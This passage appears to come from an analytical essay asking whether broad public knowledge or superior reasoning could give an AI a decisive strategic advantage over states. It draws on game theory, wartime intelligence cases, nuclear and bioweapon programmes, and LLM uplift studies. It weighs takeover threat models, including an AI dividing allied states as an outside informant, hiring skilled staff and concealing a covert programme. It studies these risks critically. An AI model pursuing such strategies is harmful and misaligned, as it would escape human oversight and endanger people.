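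Hirshleifer then lets people invest in growing more corn. Public news becomes useful because everyone can move their investment to where it will produce more, but the gain is small. An informed person ends up with 202.5 units in a good year if the news is public and 337.5 if he alone has it.

A published fact can still give an edge to whoever makes better use of it, because real people, unlike the corn traders, don't all understand news as soon as they hear it. Suppose a survey in a public archive is the only evidence that site A is worth three times as much as site B. A defender who hasn't read it thinks the sites are equally valuable and guards each half the time. An attacker who has read it goes to A every time and gets an average of 1.5 times B's value, as much as if he had an undetected spy.

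The attacker would also get 1.5 if the defender had read the survey but reasoned badly about it and still split her guard evenly, so his payoff can't be used to tell whether she lacked knowledge or reasoning. In either case, he has to notice her even split to earn that much, because his equilibrium plan of picking A one time in four would earn only 0.75 against it. Researchers have measured gains of this kind in game-playing programs. But if she guards A three times in four, better reasoning gains him nothing, because every plan earns 0.75.

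The defender can remove the advantage the attacker gets from the survey by reading it and working out what to do, or by asking an AI that has read it. But the attacker can't learn from any archive where the guard is tonight. Public information therefore gives an advantage only to the side that processes it better, and only until the other side catches up.

### Limited computation

Game theory ties knowledge closely to ability. Without a tip, the attacker in the two-site game has two basic plans, A and B. With a tip about the guard's location, he can also plan to attack whichever site is unguarded, or whichever is guarded, though the latter makes less sense. More information therefore gives a player more strategies. Gossner (2010) proved the converse in *Ability and knowledge*, showing that any set of extra strategies can be redescribed as extra information. To study reasoning separately from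 information, theorists have to limit reasoning directly.

*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, working paper 1991, journal article 1993) limits the players to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. A machine's current state determines its move, and that state together with the opponent's move determines its next state. For example, an attacker that hits A until it meets the guard there, and hits B forever afterwards, needs two states. Each player chooses a machine within their size limit, at random if they like. The two machines then play the same game forever, and the score is the average gain per round.

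Ben-Porath proved that an attacker whose machine has the square, the cube or any fixed power of the defender's number of states gains nothing in the limit, because his average returns to 0.75 as both machines grow. To gain anything lasting, he needs exponentially more states. With enough of them he gets 1, the same as he gets from a tip the defender knows about. If the defender has the exponentially bigger machine, she can predict the attacker and hold him to 0.

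The weaker player defends itself by being random. A defender with *n* states can draw up a random list of *n* guard postings, each with a three-in-four chance of being A, and repeat the list forever. An attacker with enough memory could learn the list, but the number of possible lists grows exponentially with *n*, and so does the number of states the attacker needs to tell them apart.

The winning machine in Ben-Porath's proof is essentially a catalogue of opponents. It uses the opponent's moves to identify which machine it is facing, then plays the best reply to that machine. With two moves per player, there are about 10²³ ways to build a ten-state machine, and the proof allows the winning machine up to ten states for each of them. Such a catalogue is a kind of broad knowledge, but it can be complete only because the rules allow a finite number of opponents.

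Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found how many states a machine needs to predict an opponent almost perfectly. In matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the two match, it needs about 2ᵏ states against an opponent with *k* states. For *k* = 100, that is roughly 10³⁰. A machine with about 1.999ᵏ states already does nearly as well, so the advantage doesn't appear suddenly at 2ᵏ. Neyman and Spencer leave open how long the larger machine takes to learn to predict its opponent. They report a conjecture that even a machine of unlimited size would gain nothing if the game is short enough.

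These results limit what a stronger side can gain from extra computation if the weaker side can calculate the best probability for each of its options and then choose at random with those probabilities. Ben-Porath assumes that it can, because he limits how complex a strategy may be but not the computation used to choose one. A defence ministry has doctrines, budgets and habits, and its officers probably don't choose deployments at random. An opponent could find patterns in their behaviour with far less than an exponential advantage, so the theorems are little guide to what computation could gain against a ministry.

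### Resources, allies and unknown options

If the defender has a second guard, she can cover both sites, and the attacker gets nothing however much he knows or how well he reasons. The two-site game also starts afresh each round, so it can't show how an advantage might grow. In a war, an attacker might use what he captured last month to mount a bigger attack this month, and even an extra 0.25 per round could add up.

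Turning knowledge into resources takes resources too. Hirshleifer discusses Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to protect the patent, with little success. Whitney was the first to know that his machine would affect the prices of cotton and cotton land, so he could in principle have made a fortune by speculating. But he could have bet only as much money as he had, and he would have struggled to sell tips, because anyone can claim to have one. Speculating would also have been risky, because the price of cotton depended on many things besides the gin.

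The guarantee that information can't hurt applies to two players with opposed interests. But an AI seeking a decisive strategic advantage could face an alliance. Its members bargain with one another, so more information can divide them, as the forecast divided the farmers. An outsider might divide them deliberately. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies a "maven", an agent outside the game who has information that matters to the players, and works out which results the maven can bring about by choosing what to tell them. An AI that advised several allies could be such a maven, but it would need to know something they couldn't easily check or look up.

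Both players in the two-site game also know every possible move. Suppose there is a third site, C, worth 2, which the attacker has found in an obscure engineering manual and the defender has never heard of. The defender still divides her guard between A and B, so the attacker can hit C unopposed and get 2. That is more than he would have gained from an undetected spy, so in this case broad public knowledge is worth more than secret information. Once the defender learns about C from the first attack, her best response is to guard A 60% of the time and C 40%. The attacker's average gain drops to 1.2, which is still above the 0.75 he gets in the two-site game, because she has more to protect with the same guard.

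## Historical cases of secret and public information

### A bomb design from public sources

An attacker in the two-site game gained more from an obscure engineering manual than from an undetected spy. In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons for the American government, began testing how much a small country could achieve with published material. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because officials wondered which country would be the next to get the bomb.

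According to the National Security Archive (2025), the rules required the weapon to have a "militarily significant" yield. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified material. They could communicate with the committee that monitored them only in writing, since an expert's facial expression might have given something away. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three and ended in April 1967.

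The verdict was favourable but vague. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the experiment's summary report, told the physicists their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, objects that there is no good evidence the design would have worked. Two reviewers wrote at the time that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The laboratory's calculations, which used computer codes the physicists didn't have, also differed from some of the physicists' numbers. Censors have removed nearly everything else about the evaluation.

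Since Wellerstein wrote, the National Security Archive has published records that slightly strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. In one, Frank tells officials that it succeeded, and in another a State Department official calls the design "workable". But outsiders can't check these statements because the calculations behind them are still secret.

If the design was good, the physicists' ability was part of the reason, along with public information. Frank said that the three men were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Unlike the scientists of the wartime programme, they knew from the start that a bomb could be built, because Hiroshima had made that public. A large technical literature had also appeared since then.

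Turning a design into a weapon also requires producing the nuclear material, making the parts and assembling them without being killed. The summary report put the cost of plants to produce the material at about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Frank thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints, a point about tacit knowledge. Even if everything had gone well, the imaginary country would have had in 1967 roughly what the United States had in 1945. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that public information can help a latecomer catch up in design, but not that it can put anyone ahead.

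### Crete and Midway

In May 1941, British codebreakers read German air force messages enciphered on the Enigma machine and learned that Germany was about to invade Crete from the air. Winston Churchill wrote that "at no moment in the war was our Intelligence so truly and precisely informed", a remark quoted in *Intelligence Lessons Learned from the Battle of Crete May 1941*, an American military study. The defenders lost the island even though, according to Richter in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*, they also had far more men and heavy weapons than the attackers.

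*Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete* (Milan, 2016) quotes a passage by the historian Max Hastings in which Stuart Milner-Barry, one of the codebreakers, calls Crete "the greatest disappointment of the war". Hastings concludes that decrypts could change the outcome only when British commanders and troops were strong, competent and brave enough to exploit them.

Historians disagree about what went wrong. Antony Beevor argued that General Freyberg, who commanded the Allied forces on Crete, misread the intelligence. Freyberg's son replied in a letter to the Spectator, *The truth about Crete* (1991), that his father had known nine days in advance that the whole first assault would come by air, but that his superior, General Wavell, had not allowed him to act on it. In both accounts the British had the secret, but they differ on whether Freyberg misunderstood it or understood it and couldn't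 use it.

The decrypts also gave the defenders no information about their own side once the fighting started. At one point, four New Zealand units each advanced to the same empty hilltop and withdrew, each unaware of the others. Their commander had been told the enemy's plan in advance, but nobody had the local information that a working radio might have supplied.

The military historian John Keegan used Crete in his book *Intelligence in War* to argue that intelligence makes only a marginal difference to commanders. Crete is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Germany lost forty percent of its paratroopers there, according to Curled Up With a Good Book's review of the book, and it might have lost far fewer if the garrison had not been warned, though there is no way to test this.

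Keegan also discusses the Battle of Midway, where secrets clearly helped. In June 1942, American codebreakers worked out from Japanese naval messages that a fleet would attack Midway Atoll in the Pacific. American aircraft carriers were waiting for it, and their planes sank four Japanese carriers for the loss of one of their own. Without the decrypts, the American carriers would probably have been somewhere else. But the decrypts would have been little use to a navy without carriers to send, and the pilots still had to find the enemy fleet and hit it. A reviewer for the CIA thinks Keegan's *Intelligence in War* goes wrong when it tries to draw one general thesis from such different episodes. That seems fair. Crete and Midway are consistent with the simple view that a secret's value depends mostly on its holder's ability to act on it.

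That ability can improve with practice. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945*, commanders in Tunisia were still wasting opportunities after the summer of 1942 because they were inexperienced and unprepared.

Secret information also has to be believed to be useful. The New York Review of Books recounts that Stalin dismissed warnings of the German invasion in 1941 as a British provocation. Believing a secret report can do just as much harm if the report is false. Germany's agents in Britain and the United States were either captured or turned, and those who were turned sent back false reports.

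### What stolen secrets were worth

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measures the value of stolen secrets to East Germany's entire economy. It uses the archives of the Stasi, the country's security service, which recorded the information that its informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson matched these reports to industries and tested whether East Germany's productivity caught up faster in the industries on which it received more information. They used total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

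The gaps did narrow where the information flowed. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East Germany was half as productive as West Germany, it would have been only about 43 percent as productive without its spies. Even this large gain fell far short of closing the gap before East Germany ceased to exist in 1990.

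Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain, so having many reports was worth much less than having the right ones. The gains were also particularly large in industries already close to the West German technological frontier. A plausible reason is that a factory needs skilled staff and good equipment to use a stolen design, though the result doesn't prove this.

The main worry is that East German planners may have sent both spies and investment to the industries they cared about most, in which case the investment would explain part of the result. An earlier version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* reports that the result held after accounting for several other ways technology could have reached the East. This makes the worry less serious but doesn't remove it, because spies weren't assigned to industries at random.

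The theft of American nuclear secrets is much better known, but its effect is much harder to measure. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the wartime bomb at Los Alamos, passed details of it to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. The theft must have saved time, but we can only estimate how much by guessing how quickly the Soviet Union's very good physicists would have managed alone. They couldn't have repeated the Nth Country Experiment, because much of the literature it relied on came out after 1945. The theft helped the Soviet Union end the American nuclear monopoly but didn't give it a monopoly of its own, and it still had to find uranium and build an industry to process it.

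### Small forces far from home

So far, information has mostly helped a side catch up or win a battle. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) examines small groups that took over much larger societies, in response to the view that nobody can take over the world without starting out very powerful or growing much faster than everyone else. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca Empire, both with tiny Spanish forces. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, yet by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo attributes these successes mainly to better technology and strategy, but warns that he hasn't studied the cases in detail.

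The obvious objection is that smallpox and other infections from Europe devastated the Americas, and a conqueror whose enemies are dying of smallpox doesn't need to be especially knowledgeable. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso, so it can't be necessary for conquest. But Afonso achieved much less. He took ports, and Portugal never ruled India or China, where disease didn't help it.

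Local allies are a bigger problem for the argument. By Kokotajlo's figure, native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. He counts this in favour of his view, since it means that a small force can quickly turn local people into soldiers. However, the allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and it is at least as natural to say that they won the war with Spanish help. Cortés learned about their grievances through interpreters in Mexico and could not have read about them in Spain.

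Of the three examples, Pizarro's best supports the view that public knowledge can be decisive. In 1532, he seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa much as Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma. The story of Cortés was well known among Spaniards, but Atahualpa had apparently never heard it. If he had, he might not have come to the meeting with a largely unarmed escort. Knowledge that was common in one society thus gave it a great advantage over another that had no access to it.

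Unlike Atahualpa, a modern state can read whatever an AI opponent can read. The Spaniards also had horses, steel and ocean-going ships, so knowledge was not the only advantage even in Pizarro's case.

### How much is secret

Galison (2004) estimated in *Removing Knowledge* that the classified literature of the United States was five to ten times as large as the open literature that reaches libraries. He described people in the open world as living in "a modest information booth" with their backs to a vast classified empire.

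Galison says his numbers are rough. In 2001, American officials classified around 330 million pages, about five times the 60 million or so added by Harvard's libraries, which are among the largest in the world. Some four million Americans held security clearances, eight times the number of college professors (500,000). But Galison put the total stock of classified pages at roughly 7.5 billion, the same as his figure for the Library of Congress. His estimated ratio of five to ten therefore depends on how fast the secret collection was growing and how many people had access to it, not on its size. One of his calculations of the 7.5 billion figure also seems wrong. He divides $5.5 billion of security spending by a cost of about 30 cents per document, which would give some 18 billion documents.

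Counting pages also exaggerates how much the secret files contain. Of the 33 million classification decisions in 2001, fewer than 1% classified something for the first time. The rest covered documents that drew on already classified material, so the same secret could appear in many of them. For an AI, training data is now a better comparison than libraries. At 300 words per page, the MassiveText training collection would fill about 13 billion pages, more than Galison's figure for either the Library of Congress or the classified files.

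The kind of secrets a state has matters more than the number of pages they fill. Galison describes how American classifiers distinguish "subjective" secrets from "objective" ones. Subjective secrets are short, easy to understand and soon out of date, such as the fact that two tanks have broken down. Objective secrets are technical and long-lasting, and anyone with enough skill and equipment could in principle discover them. An AI that had read the open literature might work out some objective secrets, much as Dobson and Selden tried to, but it could not learn from that literature which tanks have broken down. The secrets that mattered at Crete and Midway were subjective, as most of an opponent's plans in a future conflict would be.

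Secret files can also be wrong. Galison writes that the United States spent $2.7 billion, under extreme secrecy, on an unworkable naval attack aircraft, the A-12. He argues that several other secret projects rested on assumptions that open scientific review would have refuted. A state with a large archive of secrets may therefore have less of an advantage over a well-read AI than the size of the archive suggests.

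### How much intelligence comes from open sources

In contrast to Galison, intelligence officers often claim that most intelligence comes from public information. Friedman (2005) attributes the figure "more than 80 percent" to Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA in the 1950s. Kritz (2024) gives 80 to 90 percent, citing three other researchers. If this were right, an AI that had read everything public would already have most of what a spy agency has.

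The evidence on how much intelligence comes from open sources is poor. Mercado (2005), *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, mentions surveys that put the share anywhere from 35 to 95 percent. Mercado was a CIA analyst who wanted more money for open sources, so he had no reason to make the evidence look weak. There also seems to be no good record of which intelligence turned out to be right. The Washington Examiner's *Are spy agencies ready for open-source intelligence?* reports that Congress's auditors could find no system in the Defense Department for tracking how well its intelligence work performs. Favere (2024), who spent 15 years in the CIA's open-source units and also champions them, admits in *Debating Open Source* to having failed for years to explain to colleagues why open sources are critical.

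It is also unclear what the percentage counts. Suppose an attacker's file on the two sites contains nineteen newspaper articles and one intercepted message giving the guard's location for tonight. Open sources make up 95 percent of the file, but the message doubles his expected gain, from 0.75 to 1.5. Without the articles, though, he might not know what the sites are worth or even that they exist. So neither the 95 percent nor the doubling is a good measure of how much public information contributed. The East German result, in which a few good reports produced most of the gain, suggests that counting documents is misleading in practice too.

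Supposedly secret information is sometimes already public. Mercado describes an American intelligence officer in the Second World War who startled an admiral by mentioning the highly classified B-29 bomber, which the officer had heard about on Japanese radio. CIA officers also bought what they thought was inside information from China and later found that it was embellished material from provincial newspapers.

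Skilled investigators can sometimes uncover a secret from public material. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi (2025), in *The rise of open-source intelligence*, describe how Bellingcat, an investigative group outside government, identified the Russian military intelligence officers involved in poisoning Sergei and Yulia Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. This is probably the best precedent for what an AI could do with broad public knowledge, because the work depended on combining scraps from many places, which an AI could do for thousands of targets at once. But Bellingcat identified the officers only after the poisoning, when they had left traces. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi also stress that public data becomes intelligence only after someone with expertise has checked and analysed it.

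### Why famous cases mislead

Crete is famous partly because the result was surprising. Suppose that armies win 70 battles out of 100 when they have read the enemy's plans, and 50 out of 100 when they haven't. If historians write about all 30 of the well-informed defeats, because they are puzzling, but only 10 of the 70 victories, their readers will find three defeats for every victory and might reasonably conclude that reading the enemy's plans makes an army more likely to lose.

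Secrecy adds to the distortion. The historian Raymond Carr notes that the work of Britain's wartime codebreakers remained secret until the 1970s. Anyone writing about the war before then had to explain its battles without knowing about the decrypts, and presumably credited some generals with brilliant guesses. Successes that intelligence agencies are still hiding can't appear in any list of cases.

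Kokotajlo's examples are biased the other way, because he picked conquerors who won. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with several hundred men. He had the same kinds of weapons as Cortés and knew about the conquest of Mexico first-hand, because he had been sent there to arrest Cortés and had lost to him. His Florida expedition failed, and only four of the men who marched inland are known to have reached Mexico. A fair test of whether a small, knowledgeable force can take over a large society would include every expedition that tried, and most of the failed ones are much less famous than Cortés's.

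Glitz and Meyersson largely avoid this problem because they used the whole recorded flow of reports, including the useless ones, instead of picking out celebrated thefts. Doing the same for battles would be much harder. The list would have to include every warning that a commander received and ignored, and many of those warnings were probably burned with the rest of the headquarters' papers.

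## Unwritten skill in field studies and laboratory trials

Neither published books nor secret files contain much tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, which he summed up as "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but hardly anyone could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. It seems that an AI that learned from text would miss whatever people can't tell, but how much it misses depends on why nobody has written the knowledge down.

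### Unsaid, bodily and social knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that a learner needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. It includes the rules of language and what a cyclist needs to know to ride in traffic, including what drivers expect of her.

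Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge all feel the same to a learner, because the way to get any of them is to spend time with someone who has the skill. But in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins holds that people can write down relational knowledge a bit at a time, and that science can in principle explain somatic knowledge too. Only collective knowledge resists explanation, "as far as we can foresee". In one of his examples, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge.

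Even so, an AI may learn something that nobody can write down. Nobody has written out all the rules for speaking natural English, yet language models have learned to follow most of them from examples. The feel of risen dough is harder for a model to learn from text, because text contains so little information about it.

### A laser nobody could build from print

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment was fairly cheap, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Much was soon published about the laser, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded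 had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or somebody had moved between the two.

Scientists left some details out of their papers deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives the example of a big, heavy capacitor, which someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put on the bench. The wire from it to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

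The written instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise, and found them impossible to machine. An American laboratory used aluminium banister rail for its electrodes, and it worked well. Even the experts didn't fully understand the device. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

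Collins later said that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational, so a better article could have supplied it. A very detailed article did come out, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American laboratory set out to follow it, the staff first phoned the authors to check that the tolerances were right. Collins didn't yet know whether they would succeed. He also thought his example probably suited his argument unusually well, since the field was new and experimental. The study is good evidence that the early literature on a new device can be nearly useless to builders, but weaker evidence about technologies with decades of literature.

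Even experts can be slow to reproduce a result when they rely on published accounts. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which measures how little energy a crystal loses as it vibrates. Western laboratories first managed to repeat the measurements in 1999, about twenty years later, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

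In the laser study, two people described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed. An AI that had read everything about a device would be in that person's position.

### Weapons programmes

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If the experienced designers died without training successors, they say, the weapons would in a sense have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted to build them again would partly have to reinvent them.

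Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, relies heavily on how long copying took. Even with the details from Klaus Fuchs and Stalin's full support, Soviet designers needed four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build it. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

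This comparison is suggestive, but other factors could explain the delays. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, and that would have taken years however skilled its designers were. Tacit knowledge alone also doesn't easily explain the British delay, because Britain had people with first-hand experience. They may have had only a small share of the skill, which was spread across the several thousand staff at Los Alamos, or the main constraint may have been factories and money. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment didn't face these problems, because they only had to produce a design.

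MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers. By the 1990s, the laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but the designers insisted that these didn't replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced. Few experts would call their own judgement replaceable, so this testimony deserves somewhat less weight. MacKenzie and Spinardi don't rule out that somebody willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly.

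Biological weapons programmes have an even worse record. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, based on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, finds that these programmes rarely met expectations, however much they spent. One reason is that living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so specialised skill matters more. An online *Book review* lists the programmes the book examines, all of which yielded little: those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

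An earlier article of the same name by Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises organisation and management. Skill spreads when people work together and talk freely, and secret programmes restrict both. The way these programmes worked was therefore partly responsible for their lack of tacit knowledge. There are only five cases, and most lacked several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much better any of them would have done with more skilled staff under the same managers.

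### A trial with novices

In the field studies, people with more skill often also had better equipment and colleagues. A randomised trial can give everyone the same laboratory and vary only the help they get. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, their tasks modelled how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The only laboratory training they received was in safety.

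Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that can block answers on dangerous subjects. Since both groups had access to public information, including textbooks and instructional videos, the trial tested whether people get more out of that information with a well-read AI than by searching.

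The main result showed no sign of this. Four people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, compared with five (6.6%) of those without. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Because so few people finished, the trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. So after the trial they pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. They put the probability that access helps at all at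 85.5%.

If the pooled estimate is sound, mid-2025 models probably did not multiply novices' success rate at such tasks by more than about 2.6. For the core sequence, the pooled analysis estimated a 1.32-fold improvement, which would raise a 6.6% chance of success to only about 9%. Of the 77 people with access to AI, 73 failed to finish, which is enough to reject the bolder claim that access to a broadly knowledgeable AI makes an untrained person competent in a laboratory within two months.

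Models seem to have helped most with cell culture, where 68.8% of participants who used them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seventeen. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and harder to explain by chance. On cloning, though, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

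These results are nearly the reverse of what a simple theory of tacit knowledge would predict. Growing cells takes steady hands and the ability to recognize healthy cells, and biologists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the people who had neither a mentor nor a language model succeeded. Choosing DNA fragments from a list is much closer to what a language model should be good at. So some of the failures came from ordinary mistakes in knowledge or reasoning, which a better model could avoid without any physical skill.

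There is good reason not to apply the result to newer models. Hong and colleagues point out that biology-specific systems released since the trial make fewer errors in analysing sequences, and that people may get better at using AI. They also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. But the trial spared its participants some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

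Participants' own reasoning may also have mattered. Among those with only the internet, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The estimated association was almost as large in the group with models, though it could more easily have been due to chance. If the models had done participants' reasoning for them, the scores should have mattered less in that group. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of a single task.

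### Beating virologists on paper

Leading models of the same generation outperformed virologists with doctorates on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belong to model families that Hong's participants could use. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, had 322 questions. eWeek, quoting the study, says they covered the "fundamental, tacit, and visual knowledge" for practical work in virology laboratories.

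The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts experts' accuracy at 21.1% on the questions that don't need images, so a model could outscore them and still get most of the answers wrong.

Any tacit knowledge that a written test can cover is presumably relational, since somebody was able to put the problem into a question and mark the answer. Experienced virologists knew it but hadn't published it, or had published it where few people looked. The results suggest that models have absorbed or can work out quite a lot of this knowledge, which makes it risky to rely on as a barrier.

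The results of the test and the trial are still compatible. An expert who writes a test question has already noticed what went wrong and picked out the relevant details, whereas a novice doesn't know that their cells look odd or which details to mention. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture. A novice is also worse at spotting a bad answer. As the weeks passed, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model.

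Small mistakes also add up over a long job. Suppose a job has ten steps and a worker gets each one right three times in four. With no second tries, she finishes about 6% of the time. If good advice raised her success at each step to four times in five, she would finish about 11% of the time, nearly twice as often. Participants in the trial could try again as often as they liked, so this calculation is only an illustration. But it shows how most people could still fail after getting useful advice, and why a trial of 153 people might not detect the improvement.

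### Recording, buying and hiring skill

One reply is that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit. People film techniques or build machines that do the work, and an AI can learn from the films or buy the machines. Otherwise, it can hire people who already have the skill.

Recordings clearly convey a good deal of relational knowledge, and the novices' success with cell culture suggests that they convey some bodily skill as well. An AI can learn from all of these recordings unless developers filter them out of the training data. However, the AI's opponents can also watch published recordings, and they have less to gain because they already employ people with the skill.

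Buying can work even better, because the seller's skill comes built into the product. One British laboratory in Collins's study failed to build the laser and then bought one. But buyers need a willing seller, and they may need skill to use what they buy. Iraq bought equipment for its nuclear programme and then needed time to learn to operate it. In Ouagrham-Gormley's view, new technologies, including AI, don't remove the barrier to biological weapons because using them takes new expertise (interview summarised by George Mason University, 2024). That is often true, but not always. For example, making bread in a home bread machine takes much less skill than making it in an oven.

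The most convincing reply is that an AI could hire people who already have the skill. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped involved people moving between laboratories, and an AI with enough money could arrange such moves. It wouldn't need to teach the skill, so it wouldn't matter much that it had never built a laser itself. The trial with novices doesn't count against this plan, because it didn't test what skilled staff could do with an AI's help. Hong and colleagues mention demonstrations in which trained researchers worked successfully with AI systems, and suggest that expertise may explain why those results differed from the novices'.

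An employer needs more than broad knowledge, though. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists requirements for a nuclear weapon that include, besides physicists and chemists, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. An AI that had all of these would already be powerful, and what it had read would explain only part of its success.

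The AI would probably also have to hide what it was doing, and Ouagrham-Gormley thinks secrecy is what causes covert programmes to go wrong. Copies of an AI could share what they knew, so secrecy might hamper them less than it hampers human planners. But human employees can't easily help each other build something if they don't know what it is, and if they do know, one of them may talk. American intelligence followed South Africa's nuclear programme in reasonable detail, even though it was small and covert.

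## Ability and knowledge in human performance

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how much people's success in workplaces, cockpits and games depends on what they already know and how much on how well they think.

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as arithmetic, tend to do well on others, such as vocabulary. Psychologists use the term general mental ability for whatever these tests have in common. In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid from crystallised ability. Fluid ability is the ability to solve new problems, such as finding the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Crystallised ability is the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired, often measured with vocabulary tests. Fluid ability begins to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary usually keeps growing into middle age or later.

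Fluid ability is close to reasoning capacity, and crystallised ability is close to knowledge breadth. The two are hard to separate in people because, as Cattell argued, people use fluid ability to build crystallised ability. Many tests of general ability also measure both. For example, the American military's qualification test covers word knowledge and mathematical knowledge as well as reasoning (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, 2019). A high score on such a test partly reflects broad knowledge.

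### Knowledge on the job

Ability could improve someone's work directly, by helping them solve problems as they come up, or indirectly, by helping them learn the job. The psychologist John Hunter compared these routes using path analysis, in which a researcher assumes which factors influence which and then uses the correlations between them to estimate the strength of each influence. A correlation of 0 means two measures have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means one predicts the other perfectly.

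*Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance* (Hunter, 1986) reports that job knowledge in civilian jobs had a correlation of 0.80 with both general ability and performance. If ability improved performance only by increasing job knowledge, the correlation between ability and performance would be 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64. A higher correlation would suggest that ability also improves performance directly.

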